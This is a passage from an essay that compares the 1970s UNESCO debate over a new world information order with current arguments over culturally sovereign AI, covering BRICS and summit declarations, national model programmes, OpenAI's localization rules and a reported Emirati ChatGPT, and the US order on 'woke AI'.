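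Their complaints about culture were harder to prove. The commissioners wrote that rich countries received the best of poor countries' music and dance and sent back much of their own worst. Bogdan Osolnik, a Yugoslav journalist on the commission, said that imported programmes taught "egoistic individualism" and the ethics of money. These complaints are partly judgements of taste, and many viewers in poor countries seem to have enjoyed the programmes.

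The advocates had a stronger argument about the information that rich countries restricted. The commissioners observed that patents, copyright and export controls usually kept scientific knowledge and industrial research from crossing borders freely. Western governments therefore defended free movement for the news and films their companies wanted to sell, but restricted it for the know-how those companies wanted to keep. These governments replied that strong property rights gave firms a reason to share technology at all. That may have been true, but it meant that free flow was a policy with exceptions, and the two sides disagreed about which exceptions to allow.

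### Masmoudi, Osolnik and Hamelink

Mustapha Masmoudi, Tunisia's secretary of state for information, argued that information is "a social good and a cultural product" and should not count as merchandise. The seller of a commodity chooses the customers and the price, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can only go without. People judge a social good, such as schooling, by whether everyone can get it and has some say in it. Masmoudi complained that the market had turned people in poor countries into "mere consumers", and that freedom of information had become freedom for those who already controlled the media.

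Article 19 of the Universal Declaration gives the right to "everyone", meaning each individual. Masmoudi called it a natural right of every human community as well, because a people needs to communicate with others both to preserve its own personality and to understand theirs. If a community has such a right, whoever broadcasts to it has duties towards it. *The New World Information Order and Direct Broadcasting Satellites* (Masmoudi, 1981) discusses satellite broadcasting, where developing countries wanted a say before foreign stations could reach their people directly. Masmoudi said he did not oppose free flow itself and only wanted all nations to benefit from it fairly.

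That left the problem of what would count as fair. Nobody could state the correct ratio of foreign to domestic news, so advocates fell back on principles that states already accepted. Osolnik argued that people should read "free and balanced flow" together with four conditions:

1. respect for all nations and cultures as equals, with equal opportunities to make themselves heard in a flow that runs in many directions;
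2. recognition that values and interests differ, and that this variety deserves respect;
3. a responsibility on everyone who takes part in international communication to uphold UN principles, among them sovereign equality, self-determination and non-intervention;
4. the right of any country to protect its sovereignty and independence through a policy on culture and information, as long as it keeps to the UN Charter and international law.

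A liberal editor could accept that cultures are equal and that values differ. The responsibility to uphold UN principles is harder to accept, because governments made those principles to bind each other, and Osolnik applied them to reporters and publishers too. A reporter who exposed a foreign minister's bank account might then be accused of intervening in another country's affairs. Osolnik's supporters could point to the proviso about international law, which includes human rights law, but he did not say who would decide whether a government had complied with it.

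The Dutch communication scholar Cees Hamelink started his argument from computers and called information a national resource. Once engineers could turn news, bank transfers and crop surveys into digital signals, he saw little sense in separating "information" from "data". If a foreign company knows more about a country's ore deposits or grain harvest than its own ministry does, the ministry bargains badly. Hamelink warned that private firms abroad were gaining control of an important basis for national decisions. Argentina and Brazil took up the same idea at the UN, where they argued unsuccessfully that a state's sovereignty over its natural resources extended to information about them.

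He noticed that a country can collect information once and sell it many times without using it up, unlike copper or oil, so he thought poor countries might find it easier to exploit. He wanted each of them to use its information first to meet its own people's basic needs, and all of them to pool equipment and expertise to rely less on the North. In their UNESCO study, Pavlic and Hamelink called information technology "the command and control system" for all other technologies, a description that fits today's AI better than it fitted the computers of 1985.

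Masmoudi and Hamelink were allies, but their ideas conflict. Masmoudi treated information as a social good, which ought to circulate, while Hamelink treated it as a resource, which its owner may withhold or charge for. Masmoudi's view leads to claims about what the media should carry, and Hamelink's to claims about who owns the machines and records. Most governments that speak of AI sovereignty today make arguments closer to Hamelink's, though the idea of culturally sovereign AI draws more on Masmoudi's.

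### What governments ask of AI

A government that wants AI to suit its country may want a model that works well in its languages, such as Tamil or Korean. It may want a model that knows the country's history, manners and law. Or it may want the power to set or approve the values the model is meant to follow. A foreign company could supply the first two if somebody paid for them, but it would have to give up some of its own control to grant the third.

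The fullest joint statement comes from BRICS, a group of emerging powers that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In July 2025 its leaders warned that AI could misappropriate or misrepresent knowledge, heritage and cultural values that are "insufficiently represented in datasets". They wanted developers to respect every country's linguistic and cultural diversity, and proposed multilingual datasets and local AI talent to achieve this.

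In other passages, the leaders came closer to claiming authority over values. They recalled the "fundamental and leading role of governments" in governing AI and supported each country's right to make its own rules within its jurisdiction, "while upholding fundamental rights". They worried that realistic fakes could incite social unrest and undermine trust in public institutions, and wanted tools to flag disinformation quickly. A government that wanted to dictate how chatbots discuss its ministers could quote these lines, but it would be stretching their meaning, as ministers of information could stretch the word "responsibility" in UNESCO's 1980 resolution.

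The demand on copyright has changed direction. In the 1970s India and Brazil wanted weaker protection for patents and copyright, so that more of their people could use foreign inventions and books. The BRICS leaders still asked for technology transfer, but also for protection against unauthorised AI use and fair payment for the works involved. Hamelink's idea of information as a resource helps explain this change, since Indian newspapers and Brazilian songs are now raw material for foreign companies and their owners want payment.

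The New Delhi summit of February 2026 produced a much thinner text. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 endorsing countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. India, Singapore, South Korea, Brazil and Saudi Arabia endorsed it, as did the United States, China, Russia and Iran. The endorsers promised to work together "while respecting national sovereignty" and to support "locally relevant innovation" within national laws. The declaration does not mention culture, language or values, and contains the word "voluntary" ten times.

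In *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance*, Gillwald (2026) asked on the eve of the declaration whether delegates would build on the "far stronger" BRICS statement. She founded Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, and had watched South Africa's plans for the G20 in 2025 shrink from ministerial declarations to weaker statements by the chair. She argues that the international order never served most countries equally, so its decay does not alarm them as it does Canada or Europe. Her account helps explain why these governments keep seeking sovereignty and why a text the United States signed contains so little.

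Other BRICS meetings produced wording somewhere in between. A BRICS text on culture, published by India's Press Information Bureau, puts respect for national legislation and sovereignty in the same sentence as linguistic diversity and cultural heritage. BRICS ministers encouraged using AI on linguistic and cultural problems, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance*. BRICS leaders adopted a declaration in New Delhi in September 2026. Zhang (2026), in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, reports that it describes AI as an opportunity for growth and calls for respect for the diversity of cultures in a separate passage on exchanges between peoples.

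National programmes show more clearly what each government will pay for. Digital Watch's *AI governance moves South* (2026) reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, presented five principles at the February summit, including "national sovereignty", which meant rights over data and digital assets. Another was that ethical norms should guide AI, though the summary does not specify whose. In 2025, the government's IndiaAI Mission chose a start-up, Sarvam AI, to train a model in India that would work in Indian languages.

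Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complains mainly about who owns AI. *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* (D'Auria) quotes him calling it a possible "tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires". His remedy at the Rio summit was more openness. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025) reports that the leaders there advocated open-source AI and shared technology. Brazil's national AI plan also provides for models in Portuguese, trained on national data that reflect the country's cultural and linguistic diversity.

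Singapore pays for SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and publishes them for anyone to adapt. Its engineers have built versions on models from Google and, more recently, the Chinese company Alibaba. They want to correct an American slant but evidently do not think they must own every part to do so.

In 2025 South Korea's science ministry picked five teams to build an independent Korean model that would perform nearly as well as the world's best. In January 2026 it dropped two of them, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver Cloud's model relied on a component from Alibaba. The objection was to where the component came from, which has little to do with the values the model expresses.

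Saudi Arabia comes closest to national control over an AI system's values. Humain, a company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic chatbot in 2025 and promoted it as fluent in Islamic culture, values and heritage. The government does not need to demand authority over those values in a declaration, because it already controls the chatbot's owner.

| Who | Language coverage | Cultural knowledge | Authority over values |
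|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS leaders, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Only by implication, through each state's right to regulate |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | No | No | No, beyond respect for sovereignty and national law |
| India | Yes | Some | No; sovereignty refers to data |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | No; the complaint is about private concentration |
| Singapore | Yes, for the region | Yes | No; anyone may alter the models |
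| South Korea | Yes | Some | No; the emphasis is on home-made parts |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | Yes in practice, through ownership |

Governments' open demands therefore mostly concern language and knowledge. China, Vietnam and Russia go further and regulate by law what AI services may generate. Diplomats elsewhere may also want authority over values but avoid writing it down, because claiming it would invite comparison with those countries. Still, a case for culturally sovereign AI has to go beyond what these five governments have asked for, and its supporters have to supply the argument themselves.

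### From biased models to the state's right to decide

At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. No model is neutral, because somebody has to choose how it answers contested questions.
2. A few foreign companies make the models that most countries use.
3. A people may shape its own culture.
4. So the state may set the value target of the AI that its people use.

A student in Bangkok might ask an AI model whether Thailand should keep its king. Laying out the arguments on both sides treats the question as open, which is itself a political position in Thailand. A deferential answer treats it as settled, and a refusal treats it as improper. The developer has to choose one of these responses, and calling the choice "balanced" does not remove the value judgement. The news agencies had the same difficulty with their professional standard of "what is out of the ordinary", which seemed impartial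 to those who applied it.

Critics can fairly reply that some models are still fairer than others. Judges have backgrounds and opinions too, but few people conclude that the accused may as well choose the judge. A model could also explain how Thais, Swedes and others see the matter, though an advocate of national control can accept this and still ask who decides which views to include. Researchers can measure how far today's models lean, and towards whom. The case for national control depends on that lean being large enough to matter, and on AI changing how people think and live. Advocates in the 1970s mostly assumed that television had this effect.

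Hamelink's warning about supply still holds. A ministry that drafts its letters and school materials with a foreign model has moved part of its judgement abroad. But open-weight models, which Singapore's engineers retrain for their region, weaken this argument considerably. Advocates can answer that those engineers still depend on the next release, and that most of the model's training text is still foreign. Jan Pronk, the Dutch member of the MacBride Commission, described a similar trap, in which poor countries could not change the information order without economic power, which they lacked partly because of that order. He recommended that they rely on each other and partly cut their links with the rich world's market.

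His Indian colleague George Verghese recommended a cheaper approach, urging India to choose equipment that was "simple, rugged, low cost" and easy to maintain, and to resist buying things to keep up with richer neighbours. The BRICS leaders came close to his position when they encouraged "resource-efficient, specialized, and open" models. Cheap alternatives strengthen the case for building a national model but weaken the case for controlling foreign ones, because if Thais can have a good Thai model for a modest sum, the Thai government has less reason to interfere with the others.

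Hardly anyone denies that a people may shape its own culture, and Western governments had accepted this at UNESCO. The advocates of national control wanted some power over what their cultures borrowed. Critics usually object that cultures have always borrowed, so there is no pure original to defend, but the advocates' case did not depend on one. Hugo Gutiérrez Vega, a Mexican professor who argued that the culture industry moulded its consumers' minds, also said that nobody wished "to set the clock back". Gandhi admitted that the European languages her colleagues spoke and the textbooks they had studied had conditioned them.

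None of this establishes a right for governments. A people may shape its culture through novelists, parents, temples, newspapers and public arguments, with the state as one participant among many. To derive the state's authority from the people's right, advocates must also assume that the state speaks for the culture.

### Whether the state speaks for the culture

Cong finds that the movement of the 1970s seldom examined this premise. Masmoudi and others called freedom of information a right of groups, but the debate did not settle how to identify the group or who would exercise its right. The problem is most serious in states with many peoples, where developing a national culture tends to mean developing the majority's, and minority traditions survive only in token form. A value target could have this effect faster than a school system does, because a single decision about training affects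 every conversation in every province.

Some supporters of the new order saw the danger. Verghese insisted on freedom and balance "at home as much as abroad". Herbert Schiller, an American critic of the media industry, warned that privileged groups in poor countries might use the struggle against foreign domination to restore their own dominance. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (1981), a Swedish body sympathetic to the third world, called information "neither a commodity nor propaganda" and placed it within the "autonomous power of the people". The foundation thus kept Masmoudi's objection to the market but did not give the power to ministers.

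The advocates' best defence is that the state need only be more answerable to the people concerned than a foreign firm is, even if it expresses their culture imperfectly. Somebody will decide which values an AI model is trained to follow, and for most countries the present alternative to their own government is a company in California or China. Thais cannot vote out that company's managers or easily sue them for getting Thai history wrong, but they have at least some means of putting pressure on their own government.

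States also have bargaining power with multinational companies that poets and village councils lack, and that most newspapers lacked in the 1970s. They can legislate, spend, refuse access to their markets and join with other governments, as the non-aligned countries did to create their news pool. Democracies already accept a version of national control in schools, where ministries decide what children should learn about their country's past. Advocates can argue that a tutor that runs on a language model should be subject to at least as much public authority as a textbook.

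A weak state does not leave the people in charge either. Advocates of the new order often cited Chile, where most broadcasters and newspapers were commercial and the constitution protected their freedom. With support from the CIA and the US information service, the mainstream media attacked the elected government of Salvador Allende until the coup of 1973. The private owners did not obviously represent Chilean culture any better than the government did. The advocates concluded that a country needed other media in which the public participated, which are not quite the same as state media.

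They also denied that a national policy must lead to censorship. A government can censor without a formal communication policy, and it can have a policy on newsprint, training or minority languages without regulating content. For AI, this defence works best where the state limits itself. Few people object if a government pays for a model, publishes the instructions its trainers follow, applies them in its own schools and offices, and leaves citizens free to use something else. Singapore does roughly this, and it requires only the claim that an elected government may speak for the public in its own services.

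A government that wants to set the value target for every model its people use needs the full premise, and the comparison with a foreign company helps its case less. Managers in California may know little about Thailand, but they have no stake in whether it keeps its king. The Thai government does have a stake, so by setting how models answer the student's question, it would be deciding how people may argue about the state.

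## The case for free flow and shared models

Most of the editors who opposed UNESCO's proposed remedies in the 1970s accepted that international news served poor countries badly. They objected that each remedy gave some official a way to stop a story, and they expected officials to use it on stories about themselves. A similar concern now arises when a government has a stake in how a chatbot answers a question, such as one about the Thai king.

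### How a veto could arise

None of the proposals mentioned censorship, so editors had to explain how each would lead to it. One was the Soviet proposal on state responsibility, where the quarrel began, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Struggle over press freedom nears decision*. If a French reporter wrote that a central African president had emptied his country's treasury, the president could already expel the reporter and ban the newspaper in his own country. Under the Soviet proposal he could also complain to Paris, and France would have to acquire a censor's powers and use them on his behalf.

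The plan to protect journalists was more attractive, because reporting was often dangerous, but it amounted to licensing, as the MacBride Commission had recognised. A ministry could refuse a card to a critic or withdraw it after an unfavourable article, and a reporter without a card might be in more danger than before. *No nanny for the news*, a Christian Science Monitor editorial from the time of the Belgrade conference, made this case against UNESCO as an "international nanny".

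Ministers would issue journalists' licences, and they are often the people with most to fear from a good reporter. This weakens a comparison that defenders of licensing could make with doctors and lawyers, whom democracies license without taking away their freedom. A medical board protects patients from bad doctors, and its members are rarely the patients.

Press codes ask for accuracy and responsibility, and someone has to judge whether reporting meets those standards. In 1980, a large share of the governments that would have supervised an international code ran their own newspapers. *UNESCO's threat to press freedom* (Lunghi, 1981), published in the magazine *Index on Censorship*, contrasted UNESCO's new task of defining an information order with a 1946 UN resolution that had called freedom of information "the touchstone of all the freedoms". Lunghi feared that governments were about to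 put their own definition in its place.

Some editors concluded that Western diplomats should not negotiate at all. Time's *Third World vs. Fourth Estate* described a 38-member American delegation quietly trying to soften the draft media declaration in 1978 while the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* argued against any compromise. "What on earth have Pravda and the New York Times to bargain about", the *Times* asked, when the subject was the definition of news. On this view, even a mild text is a defeat because it concedes that governments may define news. Refusing to bargain looks like a tactical mistake, since the negotiators got the article on state responsibility removed by bargaining. But the principle is harder to dismiss, because even the softened declaration listed causes that the press ought to serve.

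### The Talloires Declaration

In May 1981 the World Press Freedom Committee gathered news executives at Talloires, in the French Alps. Time's *Confrontation at Talloires* counted 60 print and broadcast organisations from 24 countries, including the four news agencies whose dominance had started the debate. M'Bow was the guest speaker, and he and the delegates argued so fast that his interpreter could not keep up. He denied that he wanted to muzzle anyone and said he had a duty to carry out what UNESCO's members had voted for.

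Some critics came from outside the West. Cushrow Irani, who published *The Statesman* in Calcutta and chaired the International Press Institute, warned M'Bow that UNESCO's measures would "transform the press into an instrument of governments". His newspaper had resisted Indira Gandhi's censors only a few years earlier, so he knew from experience that a government could demand a fairer hearing abroad while censoring reporters at home.

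The delegates' declaration has ten articles, which Chasqui, a Latin American communication journal, printed in Spanish. Most of what it rejects is in the ninth article. The signatories rejected an international code of ethics, arguing that the variety of opinions makes one impossible. They accepted national codes if journalists wrote them and followed them voluntarily. They asked for the ordinary protection of the law and no special status, and opposed any scheme to control journalists on the pretext of protecting them. They also rejected special qualifications that might amount to licensing.

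In the same article, the signatories wrote that the press's professional responsibility is to look for the truth, and that legislating any other responsibility destroys its independence. That leaves almost no room for public duties, such as the requirement in many democracies that broadcasters cover elections fairly. But the declaration also includes a duty of this sort, that existing outlets should reflect different points of view where a country has too few independent ones. The signatories did not explain how anyone would hold the outlets to it.

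The signatories conceded a good deal on equipment, recognising that new technology had left the media of many countries behind and supporting efforts to correct the imbalance. In the tenth article, they asked UNESCO to "abandon attempts to regulate news content and formulate rules for the press" and to turn to practical problems instead. They listed technical progress, professional exchanges, equipment transfers, lower communication tariffs and cheaper newsprint. Lower tariffs would have helped with one of the strongest complaints from advocates of the new order, the high price of sending a message between neighbouring poor countries.

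The signatories closed with an argument about equality, rejecting the theory that some peoples are ready for a free press while others are too undeveloped to enjoy one. Supporters of the new order had accused the West of looking down on poor countries. The signatories could reply that it was more condescending to think Kenyans needed a government ministry to choose their news.

Murray Gart, editor of the *Washington Star*, urged members to withdraw support from UNESCO if it carried on, but the conference voted him down. According to *Time*, most delegates agreed with Anthony Day of the *Los Angeles Times* that it was better for the West to "stay in for now and fight". Most press-freedom groups still held this view when the Reagan administration left UNESCO. In *The U.S. and UNESCO*, a Heritage Foundation memorandum, Geran (1983) argued instead that membership itself lent authority to an organisation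 hostile to American values.

The publishers' international federation, FIEJ, went beyond refusal and presented its own *Code of Newspaper Practice* (1981) as a direct answer to UNESCO and a model for the third world's new newspaper industries. The code was voluntary and no government was involved in it, but it shows that Western publishers also had norms they hoped other countries would adopt.

### Schiller's reply

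The Talloires signatories favoured a variety of independent media and praised advertising as the source of a newspaper's independence, but they did not mention concentrated ownership. Herbert Schiller thought this omission explained the whole free-flow doctrine. In his view, everyone may have the right to send news across a border, but only a few companies own the means to do it, and a rule that forbids governments to interfere leaves those companies in charge.

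*De Unesco en de vrijheid van informatie* (1996), a Dutch-language article on UNESCO, summarises Schiller's historical argument that free flow served American economic and political interests after 1945 and slowed the spread of socialist ideas in Europe and Asia. Schiller wrote that free flow gave American policymakers "a powerful cultural argument".

The history of the Associated Press supports him. Until the 1930s, European agencies in a cartel divided the world among themselves, and Reuters controlled much of the American news that reached other continents. Kent Cooper, who ran the Associated Press, complained in his memoir *Barriers Down* (1942) that Reuters told foreigners about Indian raids, lynchings and strange crimes, and hardly ever anything to America's credit. Indira Gandhi made the same complaint about coverage of former colonies in 1976. Cooper wanted open competition, and his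 agency was big enough to win it. India and Tunisia had no agency of that size, so open competition helped them much less than it had helped the Americans.

The principle of free flow is not wrong just because the agencies profited from it. It also protected dissidents, who owned nothing, and Soviet citizens who listened to foreign radio. Schiller is better read as showing that free flow is incomplete. Its defenders promised many voices, but when four agencies supply most of the news, somebody has to pay for the other voices. The Talloires signatories partly accepted this when they asked for equipment and cheaper tariffs. They disagreed with Schiller's allies about whether that help would come without pressure on those who already had the equipment.

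American coverage of UNESCO tested free flow in practice, since no government told the papers what to print. The papers did poorly, judging by the National News Council's study of coverage of the Belgrade conference, which found that none of the 448 news reports covered UNESCO's basic work. Editors would naturally be interested in a threat to newspapers, but a reader who relied on them would hardly have known that the agency did anything else.

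Roger Heacock, who had analysed press coverage of UNESCO's communication meetings in 1977, thought the coverage was a systematic campaign by press organisations, with help from the news agencies. The Council's counts could have arisen without a conspiracy, because a few wire services supplied much of the copy and every editor who received it had the same professional interest. The coverage also contained little on the substance of the debate. The foreword to McPhail's *Electronic Colonialism* (1981) criticises Western media for paying the debate little attention and leaving the public poorly informed.

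Time's article on Talloires misreported the MacBride Report. UNESCO's delegates had not adopted the report, and it proposed no protected status for journalists. Time told readers that UNESCO's members had adopted it and that its proposals included measures to "protect" journalists, a word the magazine called a euphemism for licensing.

These errors and omissions support Schiller's claim that owners can distort the news without a censor. They are weaker evidence for a government remedy, because a private body counted the stories and published the result. But this kind of self-correction works only while the press tolerates it. The *New York Times* had always refused to cooperate with the Council, which closed in 1984 with little support from the press it monitored.

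### Adapting a leading model

The current case for shared models starts with cost and quality. Few countries can train a model that matches the best, and a weaker one disadvantages the people who have to use it. A nurse who asks about a drug interaction, or a farmer who asks about a crop disease, needs a correct answer in a language they understand, and their questions have little to do with national values. If a government steers them to a domestic model that is wrong more often, they get worse answers for the sake of a principle that matters mainly for other kinds of questions.

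The second step is technical. Developers can adapt a model to a country without rebuilding it, because much of what makes an answer sound local comes from post-training. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reports that OpenAI adapts its models to local markets in post-training because retraining them would cost too much. To improve a dialect, its engineers make small adjustments so that the model uses more of the samples it saw in its bulk training text. This suggests that they can do little for a dialect or tradition that hardly appears in that text.

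OpenAI sells this idea as OpenAI for Countries, a scheme launched in May 2025 that offered governments local data centres, a start-up fund and a ChatGPT customised to their language and culture (OpenAI, 2025). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a conference in Malaysia that month, "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering." Kiril Evtimov, chief technology officer of the Emirati company G42, appeared beside him and called this "probably as sovereign as it will get" (Schwartz, 2025). Evtimov also recommended open-source models for particular jobs, such as government services, when other costs grew too high.

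Tanner and colleagues make a broader case. They warn that domestic systems may perform worse and be less secure than foreign ones, and may leave governments with data centres and models that nobody uses. Separate national systems could also slow the spread of useful AI and be harder to connect. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country works out where it depends on others, spreads its purchases among several suppliers and insists on being able to switch. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give money to the Brookings Institution, which published the report. That is a reason to check the argument, though a dominant supplier would be unlikely to want countries to avoid relying on one supplier.

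Kwon's metaphor hides the main difficulty, which is that OpenAI decides what changes a government may make, just as a carmaker decides how far the steering wheel turns. Supporters of shared models see this as partly an advantage, because it keeps a government from turning the model into a mouthpiece. For the government, it means that a foreign company has the final say over the model's values, even if the model sounds local.

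The offer also differs from the one at Talloires, where the signatories wanted poor countries to have their own presses and newsrooms, which would have kept working if donors lost interest. A customised ChatGPT stops working when the contract ends. Open-weight models are a closer match, because a copy in Singapore or Nairobi keeps working whatever the developer does. The free-flow position is therefore stronger when "shared" means that many people hold the model and can choose among several than when it means that many governments rent from one company.

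### OpenAI's localization rules

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on 6 February 2026, sets out the company's rules for adapting models to countries. Localization may affect language and tone but may not change "the substance or balance of facts presented". Under these rules, ChatGPT could explain the monarchy debate to the student in Bangkok in polite Thai, with royal vocabulary, but it could not omit the republican side to please the palace.

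Laws can still force omissions. OpenAI promises that when it leaves something out because of a legal requirement, the response will tell the user what type of information was removed and why, without revealing the content. It also promises to mark any added material. The student might read that the model has left out some criticism of the monarchy because Thai law prohibits it.

A notice like that is useful because it tells the student that there is something to look for. When Indira Gandhi's government imposed censorship in June 1975, some Indian newspapers alerted readers by leaving columns blank where editorials should have been, and the censors soon banned the blanks. A government can ban OpenAI's notices in the same way, and the company would then have to break its rule or leave the market.

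The notices also work only for what somebody has removed. A model trained to describe a ruler warmly, or to put the official view first and the criticism last, gives a complete answer, so there is no gap to label. The rule on the balance of facts is supposed to prevent this, but outsiders can enforce it only by comparing many answers across versions.

The promises about facts and omissions cover products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. A second group of rules covers every deployment, including those for governments, but it includes no promise that the facts will stay balanced. Under these rules, OpenAI will not let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance. It also will not let them be used to manipulate people, whether through targeting or on a large scale, to undermine their autonomy or to erode their part in civic life.

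### The version for the Emirates

That gap matters because, the same day, Albergotti reported on the news site Semafor that OpenAI was working with G42 on a ChatGPT tuned to the United Arab Emirates' language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told him it was for the government's own use. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42.

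OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, alongside a second product under different rules. It would change the global version where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and tell users when it did so.

| OpenAI's rule | Reported plan for the Emirates | Do they fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Language and tone may change | Fluency in the local Arabic dialect | Yes |
| Users must learn what kind of content the law removed, and why | Notices in the global ChatGPT when a legal restriction applies | Yes |
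| The substance and balance of facts stay the same in OpenAI's consumer products | A government version that may follow the monarchy's political line | Only if a government version is not a consumer product |
| No deployment may manipulate people at scale or erode civic participation | The same political line, perhaps with content restrictions | Depends on who uses it, and for what |

A government may reasonably want an assistant that drafts letters in line with its policy, since civil servants already write that way. The problem arises when the public uses the same system, for instance in a school tutor or a portal that answers questions about residence permits. Citizens would then get the government's position from something they know as ChatGPT, and the promises made to consumers might not cover them.

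OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, and its developers are adding the local curriculum and teaching methods. Estonian parents can read the curriculum, complain about it in the newspapers and vote against the minister responsible. Localization is therefore much less worrying there than in a monarchy without competitive elections, but OpenAI's rules are the same for both kinds of government.

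The Emirati version does not seem to have been launched. On 2 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. The official account, in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), contains nothing about a specially tuned ChatGPT, political content or speech rules. The tuned version may have been dropped or delayed, or officials may have preferred not to publicize it.

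The best-described project turns some of the emirate's regulations into a form that AI systems can use. The systems help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that the pilot is already running on food imports. The computing takes place in data centres inside the country. According to Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, a senior official dated the partnership to early 2026. Albergotti described the tuned version at about that time, but nothing shows that they are the same project.

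The other agreements cover the state oil company, a sovereign wealth fund and a five-year plan to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government, businesses and schools. Most of this supports the case for shared models. Checking a shipment of frozen chicken against import rules requires accuracy and a clear record, and an Emirati value target would add nothing. Values matter more in schools, but the published account does not explain which ones the models will follow there.

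OpenAI also has a financial interest in keeping its Emirati partners happy. MGX, an investment firm backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that Altman signed the new deals while seeking Middle Eastern money for a very large funding round. The Emirates were also the first partner in OpenAI for Countries, with plans for a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. These ties don't show that OpenAI has bent a rule, but they do mean that it is the sole judge of its own rules in a dispute with one of its investors.

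The argument for shared models also assumes that the global version starts out free of national censorship. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), published by the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, casts doubt on this. The Board's researchers asked leading models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write critical material, such as flyers and poems, about governments in different countries. The models were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The Board did not establish whether the developers intended this. The models may have learned from their training text that people seldom criticise certain rulers, or that doing so is dangerous. Either way, a shared model could give the least help to dissidents under restrictive governments, who should be among those it helps most.

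### Washington's own value target

The United States is still the main advocate of free flow, which it now applies to AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the point at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, although the United States endorsed the summit's declaration.

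The argument against an international body that sets rules for AI resembles that of the Talloires editors. Such a body would give governments that censor a say over systems used in countries that do not. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained about vague "codes of conduct" that promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values. The Talloires editors could have made the same complaint about vague codes, but not the one about American values, because they objected to governments putting any country's values into a code.

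The US government promotes AI exports rather than rules. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order creating a programme to sell American AI abroad as complete packages. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications, which the government can support with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The order's stated aims include making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, which in practice means China. OpenAI's scheme overlaps with this policy. The company's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes helping governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government".

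Free flow in the 1940s also combined a principle with an export interest, and Schiller would have recognised the pattern. An export programme is not coercive in itself, since a country can decline the package or buy a Chinese one. But under such a programme, "shared models" means American models promoted by the US government.

Trump signed another order the same day, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. When users want facts, models must be truthful, attend to historical accuracy and admit uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. Models must also be ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names "diversity, equity and inclusion" as the main danger, and includes under it concepts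 such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

This is national control of a value target in the strict sense, because a government has decided which values a model should express and has made its purchases depend on them. Calling those values "neutral" does not settle the matter, just as "balanced" did not in the Bangkok student's case. Many American scholars regard unconscious bias as a research finding, contested like others. A government takes a side when it classes unconscious bias as ideology, and it would also take a side if it required models to teach it.

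Defenders of the American order rightly point out that it applies to what the government buys, and that its text says officials should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Companies can comply largely by disclosure, such as showing agencies a model's instructions or specification. Americans who want a chatbot steeped in critical race theory can still have one. Singapore's policy similarly leaves people free to use other models. The American order is much less restrictive than an Emirati chatbot with a royal political line would be if the public had to use it.

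The order's scope is less narrow than it looks, because keeping one specification for federal customers and another for everybody else costs money and invites embarrassing comparisons. A developer that wants government contracts has a reason to apply the federal standard to its general model, which it then sells in Nairobi and Jakarta, perhaps with help from the export programme. Kenyans and Indonesians would get an American president's idea of neutrality without either government having imposed it on them. Nobody appears to have shown that this has happened. OpenAI's rule about the balance of facts already resembles the order's first principle, so any effect would be hard to separate from what the company wanted anyway.

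The order weakens the American argument more than it weakens American practice. Washington can still object when a state blocks foreign models or punishes people for what they ask, but it can no longer claim that governments have no business specifying a model's values. Kenya's ministries would be following the American example if they bought only models that met a Kenyan definition of neutrality, with its own list of suspect doctrines.

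## The case for control by the public

If Kenya wrote its own definition of neutral AI to replace one written in Washington, most Kenyans would have no more say over it than before. Supporters of public control start from that objection. They want the people who use a system or live with its effects to decide what counts as neutral, instead of a foreign company or a minister.

### The right to communicate

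Jean d'Arcy, a French broadcaster who ran the United Nations' radio and visual services, supplied the legal language for this position. He wrote in 1969 that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights would one day have to include "the right of man to communicate", a broader right than the right to information in Article 19. Satellites were about to let a few countries broadcast to all the others. A government could satisfy the right to information by allowing those broadcasts in, but a right to communicate would also give viewers a way to reply.

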